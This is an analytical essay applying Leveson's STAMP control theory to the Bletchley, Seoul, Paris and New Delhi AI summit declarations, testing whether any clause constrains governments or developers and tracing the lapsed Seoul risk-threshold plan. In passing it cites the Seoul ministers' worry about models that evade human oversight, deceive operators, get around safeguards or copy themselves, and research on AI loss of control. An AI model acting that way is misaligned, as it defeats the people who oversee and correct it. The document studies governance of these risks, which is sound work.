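# What international AI summit declarations supply as control inputs

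## What counts as a control input, and what are the AI summit declarations?

AI summit declarations are joint political statements, not treaties, that governments have adopted at a series of international meetings on artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom hosted the first meeting at Bletchley Park in November 2023, followed by South Korea in Seoul in May 2024, France in Paris in February 2025, and India in New Delhi in February 2026. The declarations cover the risks of frontier AI (highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day) and, to a degree that varies by summit, innovation, access and economic development.

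Safety engineers would ask what a summit declaration gives to the people who have to keep a hazardous process within limits. It might set a limit on what somebody may do, provide information that somebody can act on, or only supply a topic for the next meeting.

"Declaration" here means any joint text that governments adopted at a summit, whatever its title. The Seoul summit alone produced several, which *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) reproduces in full. The term excludes pledges by companies, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that the leaders at Seoul "note" in their text.

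| Summit and host | Date | Text | Signatories | US | UK | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, United Kingdom | 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU (host's list, November 2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Seoul Summit, South Korea (leaders) | 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration, with the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science as its annex | 10 countries and the EU (names in the text) | Yes | Yes | No |
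| AI Seoul Summit, South Korea (ministers) | 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU (names in the text) | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, France | 10–11 February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | About 60 (press counts of 11 February 2025 ran from 58 to 61) | No | No | Yes |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, India | February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 88 countries and organisations (Indian government's announcement, 21 February 2026); later counts are higher | Yes | Yes | Yes |

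Anyone can check the Seoul totals by counting the names in the opening paragraph of each text. The Paris and New Delhi totals are approximate, because some tallies include bodies such as the EU while others include only states, and governments can join after the announcement.

In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, ministers promised to work out risk thresholds for frontier models. China is on neither Seoul list, so it never made that promise.

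### Safety as a control problem

The engineering vocabulary comes from Nancy Leveson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents in aerospace, chemical plants and software. Engineers have traditionally explained an accident as a chain of failures. Leveson argued in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) that this leaves out accidents in which every part works as designed but the combination is still deadly. Her alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a matter of control. A hazardous process must stay within certain limits, called safety constraints, and an accident happens when no person or mechanism keeps it there. Leveson writes in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), the book-length version of the theory, that the "most basic concept in STAMP is not an event, but a constraint."

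Suppose an aviation regulator must keep an airline within one constraint, that no airliner carries passengers while a mandatory inspection is overdue. The regulator is the controller, the body that acts on a process to keep it within its constraints, and the airline's flying is the process. Control actions are what the regulator can impose on the airline, such as regulations, certificates, penalties and orders to ground an aircraft. Feedback is the information the regulator receives about the process, such as maintenance reports, incident reports, inspection findings and occasional whistleblower reports. The regulator's staff use this feedback to build a process model, their picture of what the airline is currently doing. If the feedback stops, the model goes out of date and they start making decisions based on how the airline used to operate.

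The same arrangement repeats at the levels above and below. A legislature passes the laws under which the regulator works, and learns how well the regulation is working from government reports, hearings, lobbyists and crashes. Inside the airline, senior managers set a safety policy and a budget and receive operations reports. Managers further down issue work instructions and receive problem reports and requests for changes. Leveson calls the whole hierarchy a safety control structure. Each level imposes constraints on the one below it and needs feedback on whether they are working.

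What does it take to be a controller at all? Leveson gives four conditions, which she credits to the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby:

- Goal: the controller must have a goal or goals. In STAMP these are the safety constraints that the controller has to enforce, so for the regulator the goal is that no aircraft flies with an overdue inspection.
- Action: the controller must be able to affect the state of the system. The regulator can fine the airline or take away its certificate.
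- Model: the controller must be, or contain, a model of the system. The regulator needs some idea of how many aircraft the airline flies, which ones are due, and how its mechanics behave when the schedule is tight.
- Observability: the controller must be able to ascertain the state of the system. This is what the inspectors and the compulsory reports are for.

A body can meet some of these conditions and still control nothing. An aviation regulator with broad legal powers but no inspectors will ground the wrong aircraft, or none, because it can't tell which ones are unsafe.

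Observability is probably the condition that people most often wrongly believe they have met. Leveson's example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a light on the control panel led operators to believe that a relief valve had closed when it had stuck open. The designers had wired the light to show whether the valve was receiving power, not whether it was closed. Similarly, when a ministry reports that it has created a committee, or a company reports that it has published a policy, the report shows that someone has sent a command but not whether the command had its intended effect.

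Delay also weakens control. Leveson observes that standards can take years to write and may lag behind the technology they govern, so organisations commonly pass responsibility down to the people nearest the process, who get information sooner. For frontier AI, those people are the developers' own staff.

Even a controller that meets all four conditions can act badly. The *STPA Handbook* (2018), by Leveson and John Thomas, is the manual for STPA, the hazard analysis method based on STAMP. It lists four ways a control action can be unsafe. The examples below apply them to the airline case.

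The regulator may fail to act, for example by issuing no order when it knows of a cracked part. An action may itself cause harm, as when the regulator orders a repair that introduces a new fault. Leveson and Thomas also put actions that are too weak in this category, and their example is a brake controller that brakes insufficiently on landing. An action may be sound but come too early, too late or in the wrong order, such as an inspection order that arrives after the part has failed. An action that has to continue over time may stop too soon or go on too long, as when the regulator withdraws extra inspectors from a troubled airline before the repairs are complete, or lets a temporary exemption run for years.

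Leveson and Thomas insist that control differs from obedience. They point out that pilots sometimes have good reason to disregard an instruction from air traffic control, which is still an instruction when ignored. Whether a summit clause constrains anyone on its face is likewise a separate question from whether anyone complied with it.

### Where a summit would sit

Leveson's general diagram of a control structure has national legislatures at the top, since she did not develop her theory for diplomacy and modelled the diagram on American institutions, which she explains in a footnote are the ones she knows best. But the theory has room for a level above the state, and international arrangements appear in her accident cases. In 1995 the crew of an American Airlines jet near Cali, Colombia, meant to select a radio beacon called Rozo and typed the letter R. The flight computer used R for a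 different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned toward the mountains. Leveson lists seven possible explanations for the mismatch between what the pilot intended and what he typed, including haste, poor training and the design of the computer. The last is that no single worldwide standard covered the companies that supply navigation databases.

Recent work applying STAMP to AI does not cover international governance either. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) sought a common framework for "loss of control", which people use to mean everything from a model breaking out of a laboratory to a society slowly becoming dependent on its machines. They modeled one simple control loop during operation and applied it to an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They set aside, among other cases,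 systems with no single controller, and international AI governance is one such system.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) gets closer to governance. It models a generic frontier developer that lets an AI coding agent work on the company's own software, and it draws the system boundary around the company, with society outside as a "higher-level stakeholder". But one of its methods can also be applied to summit declarations. It treats developers' published safety frameworks as if they were early design documents, and records who is supposed to control what, with which feedback, and what the documents leave out. This produced about 50 items. Four control actions had no named person or body to carry them out, including the authority to pause or restrict a deployment and the reporting of incidents.

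Two less formal efforts go a little higher. A former risk modeller at the UK's AI Safety Institute (a government body that tests advanced models) redrew Leveson's diagram for AI in a 2026 essay that borrows her book's title. The top box is "society", meaning regulators, courts, insurers and public associations. The modeller says one of Leveson's diagrams was also a starting point for the institute's own risk modelling. At MIT's annual STAMP workshop, Chatzimichailidou, Dokas and Guo (2024), in *The role of the STAMP model in the emergence of AI perils*, began from the Bletchley summit and asked who the controller is and what its responsibilities are. They called for countries to exchange knowledge and good practice, but their slides contain no control structure that includes countries.

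So the international level has to be drawn from scratch, and authority is the difficult part. Leveson and Thomas tie control closely to authority. For example, air traffic controllers have authority over pilots, while pilots can trigger a response from air traffic control without having any authority over it. Governments at a summit are on the same level, with no body above them. The handbook allows controllers on the same level to communicate outside any control relationship, and draws this as a horizontal arrow carrying "other information". A summit declaration belongs on that arrow by default. It can become a control input in two ways. Governments can bind themselves to each other, with some means of checking compliance and some consequence for defaulting, or a government can impose a clause on developers under its own law, where it does have authority.

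### The working test

A clause in a declaration counts as a constraint only if it specifies who must do what, by when or under what condition, how someone checks compliance, and what happens if they fail to comply. Leveson does not state the test in this form, but each part corresponds to something in her theory.

The "who" guards against unassigned responsibility, which she lists among the sources of inadequate control. She gives the loss of a Milstar military satellite as an example. The data that the launcher's control software relied on contained a typing error, and the developers missed it partly because each group thought another was testing the software with the real data, when nobody was. A pledge that a few dozen governments will "work together" creates the same risk.

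The "when" is needed because control actions can be mistimed and because most constraints hold only in certain circumstances. In Leveson's example of a chemical reactor, water must be flowing into the condenser whenever catalyst goes in. Without the "whenever", an operator would not know when the water must flow. The check corresponds to the observability condition and the consequence to the action condition, because a controller that cannot respond to a breach cannot control the process.

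*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) gives a reason to include the consequence, even though most officials and companies do much of what they have promised without a threat. A Shell chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands exploded in 2014. Dutch regulators had rules for the plant and inspected it every year, but the inspections mostly confirmed that the right written procedures existed, with a few spot checks on whether anyone followed them. The inspectors also let pass conduct that they might have labelled as violations. Leveson measures risk by how much power the controls have to enforce the constraints, rather than by the odds that a part will fail. On that measure, a rule does not lower risk by much if breaking it has no consequence.

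An ordinary airline inspection rule clearly counts as a control input. The airline must inspect each engine mount at a set interval of flight hours and send the record to the regulator, and it may not fly an aircraft whose record is missing.

Clauses that fail that test can still be control inputs, meaning things that one level of a safety system sends to another to keep it safe. Some carry safety information or set up a channel for it. A clause belongs in this group if a controller could use what arrives to correct its process model, as it could with test results, incident reports or evidence that a safeguard does not work. The Seoul ministers promise such a channel when they say that they plan to share evaluation datasets "as appropriate", but it carries no information until somebody receives a dataset. Other clauses are agenda inputs, which decide what governments will discuss, study or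 schedule and require no safety behaviour from anyone. The sentence in which the Seoul leaders look forward to their next gathering in France is purely an agenda input.

One can object that this is too strict, and that Leveson would be less strict. She says that control need not be rigid, and that a higher level may set objectives and leave the means to the level below. She does not think safety always requires government regulation, and she counts culture and self-interest among the social controls. The *STPA Handbook* names "managers assigning priorities" as a form of control, which seems very similar to what a summit does when it sets an agenda.

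But a manager has authority over her staff and can see what they worked on, whereas a summit has no authority over governments and sees only what they choose to report. Leveson also accepts loose control only under certain conditions. Managing by objectives, she writes, requires explicit criteria and feedback on whether people are meeting them. She cites reports that attribute the loss of three spacecraft (the Milstar satellite and two Mars probes) partly to a badly handled move from close to lighter oversight. A soft objective therefore passes the test if someone is held accountable for missing it. Whether agenda inputs later lead to rules is an empirical question that the test can't settle.

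Carlucci and colleagues state limits of their own work that also apply to a test based only on wording. A control absent from the public record may exist in private, and two analysts with the same documents would plausibly draw somewhat different structures. For example, a government could have a confidential arrangement with a developer that does everything a summit clause leaves out. The arrangement would then be the constraint, but the test would still judge the clause by its wording.

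## Do the declarations constrain any government or company?

The declarations' wording does not constrain any government or company. No clause in the five texts passes the working test. Governments often name who should act, and in one clause they name a condition that should prompt action. They never specify who will check whether anyone acted, or what will happen if nobody did.

The declarations do little to constrain governments or companies partly because they aren't treaties, but their wording matters too. Governments can write a precise promise with no legal force, or a treaty article so loose that nobody could break it.

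### Legal status

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is "governed by international law". In his 2025 report on non-binding agreements for the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and clarifies international law, Mathias Forteau argues from the negotiating records that the convention's drafters included those words because governments also make agreements with no legal force. He quotes an American legal memorandum that gives "joint statements or declarations" as common names for such agreements.

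In June 2026, the Commission's drafting committee provisionally settled on a definition of non-legally binding international agreements. Its chair explained in *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026) that the term covers written agreements between states or international organisations. Such an agreement "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international law. The committee specified international law to leave open the possibility that the same text might bind someone under a participant's domestic law.

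States usually ratify a treaty, which enters into force on a set date, and a state that breaks it is legally responsible to the others. A government that ignores a declaration is not legally responsible to the others, though it may lose some credibility. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2022) allows for this by distinguishing documents of "political or moral weight" from international agreements.

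According to Fife's committee, whether a text is binding depends on what its participants intended. If they wrote into the text that it isn't binding, that normally settles the matter. If they didn't, the answer depends on the wording, the circumstances of adoption and the participants' later conduct, weighed together case by case. The label doesn't decide it. The International Court of Justice concluded that a "memorandum of understanding" signed by Somalia and Kenya was a treaty.

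None of the five AI summit texts has a sentence about its own legal status. The New Delhi declaration comes closest, because its endorsers describe several initiatives, and some "guidelines and principles", as voluntary and non-binding. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026), a digital policy project's summary, applies that description to the whole declaration. The endorsers probably meant that, but it goes slightly beyond their words.

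The rest of the evidence suggests that the AI summit declarations are not meant to be legally binding. Diplomats signal that intention largely through vocabulary. In *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the types of provisions*, the treaty lawyer Jeremy Hill (2024) writes that treaties use "shall", "obligations" and "parties", while non-binding texts use "will", "commitments" and "participants". The United States told the International Law Commission that it reserves "shall", "agree" and provisions on "entry into force" for binding texts. None of the three appears in any of the AI declarations. The absence of "agree" is a little surprising, since Forteau notes that G20 and BRICS leaders use the verb in many of their summit declarations. The drafters of the AI declarations therefore chose softer language than a non-binding summit text requires.

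The European Union's decision is the most clearly documented. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) records that the European Commission had told member states in November 2024 that the Paris statements would be a "non-binding instrument". National delegations discussed drafts at three meetings in January 2025. The Council's *End of written procedure* (2025) shows that they then voted unanimously for endorsement. Italy still attached a statement reserving the right to decide later whether to join one of the initiatives, a platform for public interest AI, because it had too few details. Governments evidently read these texts with some care, even when no law obliges them to act on them.

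The EU used the same procedure a year later for the New Delhi summit. The Council of the European Union circulated the draft text in *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026) on 13 February 2026, six days before the summit. The draft left the number of countries blank and listed the endorsers as "A", "B", "C", but its wording is nearly identical to that of the final declaration.

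Legislatures sit above ministries in Leveson's control structure, but they have only a small part in this process. According to the UK Parliament's guide to procedure, non-binding instruments can carry significant political commitments, including financial ones. Yet the government doesn't have to notify Parliament of them, and the House has no established route for debating them. American law is stricter. The executive must send Congress the text of any non-binding instrument likely to have a significant impact on foreign policy, and must generally publish it. But this requirement doesn't cover whether the executive does what it promised.

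A declaration can lack legal force and still meet the working test, though. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that voluntary guidance sometimes explains a practice in more detail than binding legislation, though organisations face no penalty for ignoring it. Hill's slides include a memorandum whose participants disclaim any obligation under international law but, in the same passage, give themselves sixty days to meet and develop an action plan with timetables. The AI summits could have done the same in non-binding declarations.

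### Verbs and addressees

The wording below comes from the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' copies of the Seoul texts, Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), and the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).

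| Text | Main verbs for governments themselves | Main verbs about developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration | "resolve" (to cooperate, support research, keep talking), "affirm", "recognise" | "affirm" that they have a "particularly strong responsibility"; "encourage" transparency |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | "support", "strive", "aim", "call for" | "recognize" their "particular responsibility"; "note" their pledges |
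| Seoul Ministerial Statement | "recognize our role", "plan", "aim" | "encourage" accountability and transparency |
| Paris Statement | "have affirmed" priorities, "recognize the need", "will keep addressing" | "note" earlier voluntary commitments |
| New Delhi Declaration | "take note", "recognize", "acknowledge" | "recognize the importance" of voluntary measures led by industry |

"Resolve" is the strongest verb in the Bletchley Declaration. Governments use it four times, always about cooperation, research or dialogue, and never resolve to do anything to a developer or a model. In the most ambitious of the four, they resolve to cooperate on frontier AI risks in order to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", where "as appropriate" qualifies only "act".

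In the innovation and inclusivity sections of the Seoul Ministerial Statement, ministers "are committed" to helping small firms get access to AI resources, to AI education and to advancing the technology. In the six paragraphs under "Safety", they commit to nothing and instead encourage, recognise, acknowledge, plan and aim. The reason may be that a commitment to AI education is easy to keep, whereas a commitment to control a frontier developer could require a government to give something up.

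The leaders' annex on safety science is even weaker. In it, the leaders express a "shared intent to take steps toward fostering common international scientific understanding" and list what those steps "may include", so removing any item from the list would not change what anyone has promised.

Much of the Paris text is in the past tense. Participants "have identified priorities and launched concrete actions". The priorities are headings such as making AI sustainable, and a single heading covers openness, inclusion, ethics, safety and security. One late edit shows how little the drafters wanted to claim. In the 7 February version, in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), participants still reported that they had "worked towards a mapping" of AI governance. In the adopted text, they only take note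 of efforts and discussions in other forums.

The New Delhi declaration uses the phrase "take note" six times and the word "voluntary" ten times. In diplomatic usage, to take note of something is to record that it exists without approving or disapproving of it. The endorsers therefore acknowledge the initiatives without committing to them, and the initiatives are voluntary anyway.

### One sentence from each text

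In the Bletchley Declaration, the governments at the summit pledge to "intensify and sustain our cooperation" on frontier AI risks. They promise this as a group, and no single government has a task. The same weakness contributed to the loss of the Milstar satellite. The pledge sets no baseline, so a government could count almost any meeting as more intense cooperation. It has no date beyond the hope of meeting again in 2024, no check on whether governments keep it, and no consequence if they don't.

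The Seoul leaders wrote that they support "existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand AI safety institutes, but they didn't promise to set one up. A government with no institute and no plans for one could sign and still comply with this sentence, which includes no date or consequence. Unusually, outsiders can see whether a government has an institute, but that doesn't show whether it complied, because the sentence doesn't require one.

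The ministers, meeting a day later, got nearer to something that resembles regulation:

> "We recognize our role to establish frameworks for managing risks posed by"

frontier models and systems. They confine this to their "respective jurisdictions", which is a strength. It assigns each government the territory where it has legal authority, and so avoids the problem that no summit has authority over its members. The weakness is in the verb. To recognise a role is to accept that a job belongs to you, and the ministers don't add that they will do it or by when. A government that never establishes a framework can't be late, because there is no moment at which it should have finished.

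Suppose the declarations had said that, before the summit in France, each government would require developers in its jurisdiction to submit any model above a stated risk level for outside testing. Suppose they had also said that each government's safety institute would publish which developers complied, and that the government would block the release of any untested model. That would count as a constraint, and it could still be political language rather than a treaty. It would have needed domestic legislation in most countries, which is probably one reason nobody proposed it in these texts.

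The Paris declaration comes closest to a constraint where its signatories say that they "will keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" and will "continue the work" on transparency. "Will" is the usual verb for a non-binding commitment. Digital Watch's list of signatories has 73 entries (Estonia appears twice) and includes the Vatican, a European consumer organisation, the Paris university Sciences Po and the AI company Hugging Face. The text gives no way to tell which of them should do what about information integrity. "Keep" and "continue" also mean that each signatory can meet the commitment by doing what it already does. The signatories name later meetings at which to "follow up on our commitments", including a summit in Kigali and a UNESCO forum in Thailand. These meetings could serve as a check, but the signatories gave none of them that job.

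The New Delhi endorsers "recognize the development of the voluntary and non-binding Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices. This is the part of the declaration closest to safety, and it fails on every element. The endorsers don't say who must contribute to the collection or use it, so there is no act to check. Somebody might still get useful benchmarks from it, which would make it a channel for information.

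### The strongest case for a constraint

Defenders of the declarations have their best support at Bletchley in the statement that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility for ensuring the safety of these AI systems". Both the United States and China adopted it. The statement singles out developers of "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" systems and lists safety testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures" as means of ensuring safety. One could read this as the looser kind of control that Leveson allows, which sets objectives instead of detailed rules.

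This reading has some merit, since governments did say that safety is mainly the developers' responsibility. A developer that later argued that safety was mainly up to its customers would contradict the stated view of nearly every government that matters to its business.

The duty described in the Bletchley Declaration still fails as a constraint because it lacks the criteria and feedback that Leveson requires of such control. The governments gave no criterion for "safe". For feedback, they "encourage" actors to be transparent about "their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate" dangerous capabilities. Like the light at Three Mile Island, a plan shows what somebody intended, not what happened. A developer could publish an excellent plan, neglect it, and still have done what the governments encouraged. The declaration also creates no controller who could enforce the duty, so a developer that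 publishes no plan faces no consequence under it.

The other strong candidate is in the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The ministers recognise their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of frontier models developed in their jurisdictions, "where those models or systems could pose severe risks". This is the clause with a condition, like the "whenever" in Leveson's reactor example. The ministers partly define that condition in the next two paragraphs. A model could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help non-state actors to make chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by copying itself without permission. The clause applies to governments with a frontier developer on their territory, and those governments have real power over the company.

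The ministers left it to a later exercise on risk thresholds to decide how much help with a weapon is "meaningful" and when a capability becomes severe, so on the day they signed, nobody could say which models the clause covered. And a government that "promotes" evaluations can do so by funding research or giving a speech, without ensuring that any particular model gets tested.

An earlier, more demanding version came from Bletchley, where a smaller group of leaders agreed a statement in addition to the main declaration (*The Future of the AI Summit Series*, 2026). They represented the EU and the ten countries that signed the Seoul Declaration six months later, and they met with executives from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), which the chair issued after that session, governments recognise their increasing role for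 "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken". It adds that these tests should take place before and after deployment.

The Seoul clause changed "seeing that" evaluations happen to "promoting" them and dropped the timing. Had it kept the timing, it would have fully met the test's "when". The wording may have been diluted because the Seoul ministers were a much larger and more varied group. The Bletchley version wasn't a constraint either, as it specified no consequence and deferred to "locally applicable legal frameworks". Still, the change runs against the hope that each summit would tighten the language of the last.

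The Seoul ministers also affirm the importance of acting consistently with the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, "in accordance with each state's obligations". Those obligations are legally binding, and a government that used an AI model to build a nerve agent would breach them. But they already bound the same states before the ministers met. The declaration adds no new duty, and it doesn't explain how a weapons treaty should apply to a company whose model gives good chemistry advice.

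| Clause | Who | What | When, or on what condition | Check | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley: more cooperation on frontier risks | As a group | Vague | No | No | No |
| Bletchley: developers' "particularly strong responsibility" | Yes, as a class | Partly | No | Weak: openness about plans | No |
| Seoul leaders: support for AI safety institutes | As a group | Partly | No | No | No |
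| Seoul ministers: role in establishing frameworks | Yes, in their own jurisdictions | Partly | No | No | No |
| Seoul ministers: role in external evaluations | Yes, where developers build | Weak: "promoting" | Partly: "severe risks" not yet defined | No | No |
| Paris: keep addressing information integrity | As a mixed group | Vague | No | Weak: later meetings | No |
| New Delhi: Trusted AI Commons | No | No | No | No | No |

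Reasonable people could rate a few of these cells differently. Someone might give the Seoul leaders more credit for the institutes, or call the Bletchley responsibility clause fully specific about "what". These changes wouldn't affect the last column or the overall result, because a clause has to have every element to count.

### What the texts leave out

Even a clause that passed would cover only the uses the drafters put in scope, and they left out some of the most hazardous ones. A note to the Paris Statement restricts it to "civil applications and use of AI only", which excludes military use, and adds that this is in line with the approach of previous summits. Neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Seoul texts contain such a sentence, so readers could not tell from those documents alone whether military use was covered. The New Delhi Declaration doesn't explicitly exclude military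 use either, although nothing in it concerns armed forces.

A limit that covers only civil use is awkward for a control structure, because the same model can serve a hospital and an army. The limit would bind the developer when it sells to the hospital but not when it sells to the defence ministry, even though the model's capabilities are the same.

The Seoul ministers also distinguished between civilian models. Their sentence about establishing frameworks covers "commercially or publicly available" frontier models. On a plain reading, it omits a model that a developer uses only internally, for example to write its own code. A company could therefore train a dangerous model and use it that way for months without being covered by the frameworks that the ministers had recognised as their job to establish. The sentence about external evaluations is broader, covering any model developed in the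 ministers' jurisdictions that could pose severe risks, but the sentence about frameworks is closer to actual regulation.

All of the texts also defer to national authority in some form. At Bletchley, governments twice refer to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". At Paris they say that countries "must have ownership of their transition strategies", and at New Delhi they promise to work on shared understanding "while respecting national sovereignty". This is normal for the field. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds the same deference in the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, which lets jurisdictions implement its actions in different ways, and in guidelines from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, which don't override any member's laws.

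An international agreement can leave choices to national governments and still constrain them, provided it fixes the objective and lets only the means vary. An aviation treaty, for example, can set a safety standard and let each country choose its own inspectors and penalties, and much international regulation works this way. The Bletchley Declaration doesn't fix the objective, since its signatories suggest that even the "classifications and categorisations of risk" could depend on national circumstances. One signatory could call a model a severe risk and another could call the same model acceptable, and both would be acting in line with the declaration.

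## What happened to the risk thresholds promised at Seoul?

Governments never delivered the thresholds. An international organisation ran a consultation and a survey, the UK hosted a conference, and researchers submitted recommendations. None of the 27 countries whose ministers signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement appears to have proposed a threshold at the Paris summit, and governments still had no common threshold in November 2026. The plan is worth following because, unlike most clauses in the declarations, it specified what to produce and by when.

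### What the ministers planned

At the end of the statement, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduces, the ministers wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academia. Together they would identify the thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations", and define the capabilities that could pose such risks. The ministers aimed to develop "proposals for consideration" by the Paris summit, less than nine months away.

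They had already named two kinds of capability, helping with chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight. The second includes getting around safeguards, deceiving people and self-replicating. For this second kind they counted a model's "propensity" as well as its capability, so they were concerned with whether a model tends to deceive its operators as well as whether it can.

The plan covers the design and development of any frontier model, including one that a company keeps for its own use. The ministers' sentence about regulatory frameworks does not cover models kept for internal use.

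Even a finished threshold would have been only part of a constraint, because the ministers never wrote what anyone must do when a model crosses it. It would be like an aviation regulator defining how long a crack in an engine mount must be to count as dangerous, without ordering airlines to ground aircraft with cracks that long.

The organisers invited China only to the ministerial meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Chinese representatives attended in person and joined the discussions on safety, according to *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government press release that closed the summit. But China "is not part of the agreements", MLex reported in *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), and the UK release gave no reason.

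### How the plan grew in the telling

In that release, the UK government announced that countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers' plan doesn't contain the word "shared". In the release's next paragraph, the government described the plan more accurately, as an ambition to develop proposals. Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, went further and promised that governments would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

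Parallel Parliament's *AI Seoul Summit*, a copy of the British government's later statement to the House of Commons, quotes a minister telling MPs that countries "agreed to set thresholds". Computer Weekly's headline, *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*, called the thresholds red lines. That term usually means capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards, but the ministers were describing risks that would be severe without safeguards, so a model above a Seoul threshold could still go on sale with good enough protection.

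The change from "identify" to "set" matters because identifying a threshold means researching where the danger begins, while setting one means deciding how much danger to accept. Scientists can fail at the research through no fault of the ministers, but ministers can set a threshold on poor evidence, as they often have to in other fields.

### From Seoul to Paris

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries that also does policy research, took up the subject first. It opened a public consultation on 26 July 2024 and extended the deadline from 10 September to 1 October. In its *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, the secretariat wrote that 27 countries had "committed to setting risk thresholds" at Seoul. It asked six open questions, including how governments could set a threshold and what a developer should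 have to do when its system exceeded one. Forty-five people took part.

The OECD and several research groups also surveyed experts between mid-September and mid-October. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 166 of the 379 people invited responded to at least some of the survey's 98 statements.

Robert Trager of Oxford and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI helped present preliminary results to an OECD expert group on 14 November 2024. According to the OECD (2025) summary of the meeting, some experts doubted that thresholds were the right tool. They compared thresholds to speed limits, which work because risk rises substantially above a certain speed, and pointed out that not every risk follows this pattern. Some also distinguished the level of risk, which researchers can measure at least in principle, from the tolerance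 for it, which is a value judgement.

At the same meeting, Yuko Harayama, who headed an expert support centre in Tokyo, presented a possible 2025 project to find red lines that were "technically achievable and politically feasible". One expert called the project timely, but the discussion settled instead on scenarios of how AI might develop and affect particular sectors.

The UK, which had promised to lead, put its effort into the companies' pledges. Sixteen companies had promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks, including their own thresholds, before the Paris summit. The UK AI Security Institute's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* announced a "Road to France" event to advance the science behind those frameworks, which the UK government held in San Francisco in November. The government invited attendees to suggest topics and listed methods for setting risk thresholds as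 a possible topic. This may have been a sensible use of a small institute's time, but the ministers had committed to a different task.

The most specific proposal came from outside government, in *AI risk thresholds* by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank. It recommended that countries at Paris adopt interim thresholds in words and refine them into numbers later. The proposed list included a model's ability to help synthesise biological agents, to replicate itself, and to alter and improve its own code, as well as an upper limit on the computing power used in training. CFG wanted the summit series to be permanently responsible for revising the thresholds, and each country to create a regulator by the end of 2025 to put such international standards into practice. Two of the three capabilities were already in the ministers' text, so governments could have adopted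 much of the list without new research.

At the Paris summit, the UK institute and the OECD held an expert session with people from the nuclear and aviation industries, Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office and several other organisations. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, their account of the session, reports no draft thresholds from any government. It ends with open questions, including "What actions should be taken if thresholds are crossed?"

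The Paris Statement contains no thresholds. Its signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". Based on the Seoul signatures and Digital Watch's list for Paris, 21 of the 27 countries that signed at Seoul also signed at Paris. The six that didn't were Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the UK and the US. Most of the countries behind the threshold plan therefore signed a declaration that left it out, so refusals to sign alone don't explain why the plan lapsed.

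### A control action that nobody provided

In the terms of the *STPA Handbook*, the ministers failed to provide a control action. They did not stop one too soon, because no threshold was ever in force for them to withdraw. (One can say that the preparatory work stopped too soon, but even that is doubtful, since Schuett and colleagues were still publishing results in August 2025.)

The United States stopped one such control too soon. A 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10^26 operations and imposed requirements on companies that trained models above it. The US government later rescinded the order while companies went on training larger models. The remedy there would be to restore the rule, whereas the Seoul ministers needed someone to write one.

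The governments had not said who was responsible for the thresholds. The plan names no lead government, drafting group or secretariat, and its text doesn't give the job to the OECD. This fits Leveson's account of unassigned responsibility better than it fits a broken promise, because each government could reasonably believe that the institutes, the OECD or the French hosts were handling it.

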